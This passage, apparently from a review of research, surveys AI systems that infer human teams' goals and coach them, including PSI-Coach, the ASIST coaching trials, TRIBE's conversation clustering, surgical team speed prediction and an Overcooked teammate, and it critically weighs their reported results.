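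The system models how goals lead to sub-goals and then to actions. It runs this model in reverse to infer goals from actions, a process Hyland and colleagues call *cognitive inversion*. The version they tested on human teams is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which generalises the hidden Markov model by allowing many linked variables at each time step. They built the network by hand after studying recordings of players.

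A typical problem for PSI-Coach is working out why a player walked past a room with a casualty inside. The player may have missed the room, may be hurrying to help a teammate, or may be lost. PSI-Coach uses the player's route and earlier behaviour to estimate which explanation is most likely, and it prompts the player only if the omission seems accidental. In one recorded case, a medic kept entering rooms that teammates had already reported as clear. PSI-Coach waited until the medic seemed about to enter another, then intervened. The medic turned round and afterwards used the team's messages more consistently.

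Hyland and colleagues report that the method's live inferences were 35 percent better than those of rule-based systems. Its choice of interventions agreed with human coaches 42 to 68 percent more than when it used a baseline inference method. Both results were statistically significant, but the paper gives only relative improvements, so an increase of 50 percent could mean that agreement rose from 10 to 15 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. The paper also does not report how many human coaches took part or how often they agreed with each other.

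A newer version, *iHap*, builds its network automatically from a description of possible goals and behaviours, and estimates them with a particle filter. Hyland and colleagues had tried it only on small artificial examples, such as judging whether a novice or an expert was more likely to have missed a room by accident.

### When coaching did not help

Agreement with human coaches is a useful measure only if human coaches help. In another part of ASIST, human coaches made no significant difference to team performance. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report this result in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, along with a test of their own coach on thirteen three-person teams.

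The researchers' coaching program tracks probabilities for hidden features of the team, such as coordination and motivation, instead of estimating where each person is going. It has no model of the rescue task. Other programs process the game data and send it measures such as trust, effort and unanswered requests. The researchers chose the links between these measures and the hidden features by hand, with what they call significant guesswork.

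Teams with this coach had the lowest mission scores, although they did best on a measure of collective effort. The low scores do not prove that the coach's advice did harm, because these teams had tended to score lower on game skill before the task and the coach intervened less often than any other adviser.

The effects of individual messages were mixed. After the coach pointed out that someone was not responding to a teammate's requests, unanswered requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 trials. If each trial had a 50 percent chance of showing a decrease, a result at least this good would occur about 12 percent of the time. The coach also spoke when the problem was already severe, so some improvement was likely even without the message. A more general reminder to help a teammate was followed by improvement in only 2 of 20 trials.

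*Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) examines the same teams more closely. Players acknowledged aloud 14 of 38 reminders about the time, 8 of 38 messages about requests or inactivity, and none of the congratulations. People can follow advice without mentioning it, so these figures are not acceptance rates. They are still a reason to measure p_a for each kind of message instead of assuming 0.9 for all of them. One team paused to consider the coach's message and then carried on with a plan that contradicted it.

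The coach also misread some actions. It treated a mark on a block as a request for help, but players sometimes marked blocks as reminders to themselves. In one trial, the coach prompted the team to help a player called Red, who did not know of any request. In another, there was also no request, but the message led a teammate to ask Red about it. Red then admitted having forgotten to pick up a marker, which prevented a misunderstanding. A helpful message therefore does not show that the coach's inference was correct.

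*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* also describes some evidence of better performance and some negative outcomes with AI advisers in simulated search and rescue.

In a later analysis, *TRIBE*, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) examined 222 ASIST trials by 111 three-person teams, which had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or no adviser. They sorted the trials into eight groups by what the players talked about, ranked the groups by average score, and followed how teams moved between them. After interventions by Charles River's adviser, 32.1 percent of outcomes were moves to a better group and 32.5 percent were moves to a worse one, so there was no overall gain. The adviser from Pynadath and colleagues did best on this measure, with 32.5 percent moves to a better group and 20.0 percent to a worse one. Two of that adviser's developers also helped write the analysis.

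Teams without an adviser had the most trials in the three best groups, with 16 of 28, compared with 9 of 28 for teams with the adviser from Pynadath and colleagues. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams ended up without an adviser by chance. However, they based the groups on conversations during the trials, when the advisers were already active, so an adviser could have affected which group a team fell into. The lower skill scores from before the task are better evidence that the teams started out uneven, but they cover only one adviser's teams.

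### Predicting outcomes without mental states

*TRIBE* also offers an alternative that does not estimate mental states. This method identifies recurring topics in a team's conversation, represents each trial by the share of talk on each topic, and groups trials with similar shares. The average score was 635 in the best group and 421 in the worst. Group membership explained 18.5 percent of the variation in scores in the basic version of the method and 25.4 percent in an improved version.

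To see whether this could work during a task, Jalal-Kamali and colleagues assigned teams to groups using only the beginning of each transcript. With the first 10 percent, the assignment matched the one based on the full transcript in 47 percent of trials, compared with 15.8 percent for always choosing the most common group. The match rate rose to 76 percent with the first 30 percent and to 90 percent with half. Since the group explains at most a quarter of the variation in scores, an early prediction of the final score would be much less accurate than an early prediction of the group.

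Surgery has a similar example. De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs*, predict whether an operation will be slow, medium or fast from three minutes of activity:

1. They divide the three minutes into twelve windows of 15 seconds and create one node for each team member in each window.
2. Each node stores the person's role, movements, tool use and features of their voice, such as loudness.
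3. When someone speaks, links connect that person to everyone else in the room. Other links connect each person to themselves in the next window.
4. A neural network combines information along these links and predicts the speed of the operation.

The data came from 14 complete simulated knee replacements, of which two were slow, ten medium and two fast. The researchers tested the model on teams that were not in its training data and measured its *macro-F1*, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each of the three speeds equal weight. The model scored 70.1 percent, compared with 60.5 to 67.3 percent for models without the links, the order of events or the combined structure. Only four operations were slow or fast, so one unusual team could change this result considerably.

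The model can also search for small changes that would make it predict a faster operation, such as removing some conversations or changing a member's style of speaking. De Luca and colleagues observed that operations often slowed down when surgeons talked with people not involved in the current step. But these changes may not have the predicted effect in a real operation. If the surgeon and the trainee anaesthesiologist in the earlier example had talked less, they might have saved time but missed the false belief about protamine. The researchers say experts still need to check whether the suggestions are useful.

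These methods avoid some of the hardest parts of filtering because they need no list of possible intents and no labels for what people were thinking. They can also detect problems that nobody thought to include in a behaviour model. They can show a coach that a team is likely to do badly, but they do not identify the misunderstanding, so the coach would not learn that the firefighter and the officer are heading for different bridges. A coach could use these methods to decide when to look more closely, then use a filter to work out what to say.

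### Two humans and a machine

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, tested a machine teammate with two humans at once. Their program plays Overcooked and estimates which of several simulated teams the current team most resembles. Let p(m) be the probability it gives to simulated team m, and S(m) that team's performance on a scale from 0 to 1. The current style of play then has an estimated quality of

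Q = Σ_m p(m) × S(m)

Suppose three simulated teams have performances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then Q, the average performance weighted by probability, is 0.43. If the machine's actions change the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Q rises to 0.64. During training, the machine receives a bonus for such increases, so it learns to steer its partners towards more successful ways of working together. In games with people, it uses its summary of the team's recent actions to choose its own actions.

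Ten pairs of people each played with this new machine and two others in three kitchens, without being allowed to talk. In a kitchen where the players depend on each other to finish a meal, teams with the new machine scored 479.1 on average, significantly more than the 435.1 and 423.0 scored with the other two. The differences in the other two kitchens were not significant. Ten more people played alone with each machine, and the new one was significantly better only in a kitchen where ingredients have to pass along a chain of players.

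The machine keeps one estimate for the whole team, so it can respond to how two people work together without a separate model of each. This may be enough for a teammate that only has to choose its own next action, but not for a coach that would have to tell one of the two cooks that the other has changed plans. Sheng and Paleja did not ask the players what they intended during the games, so the scores cannot show whether the machine understood them. ToMCAT identified a hidden difference between three human players and could check its answer, but it gave them no advice.
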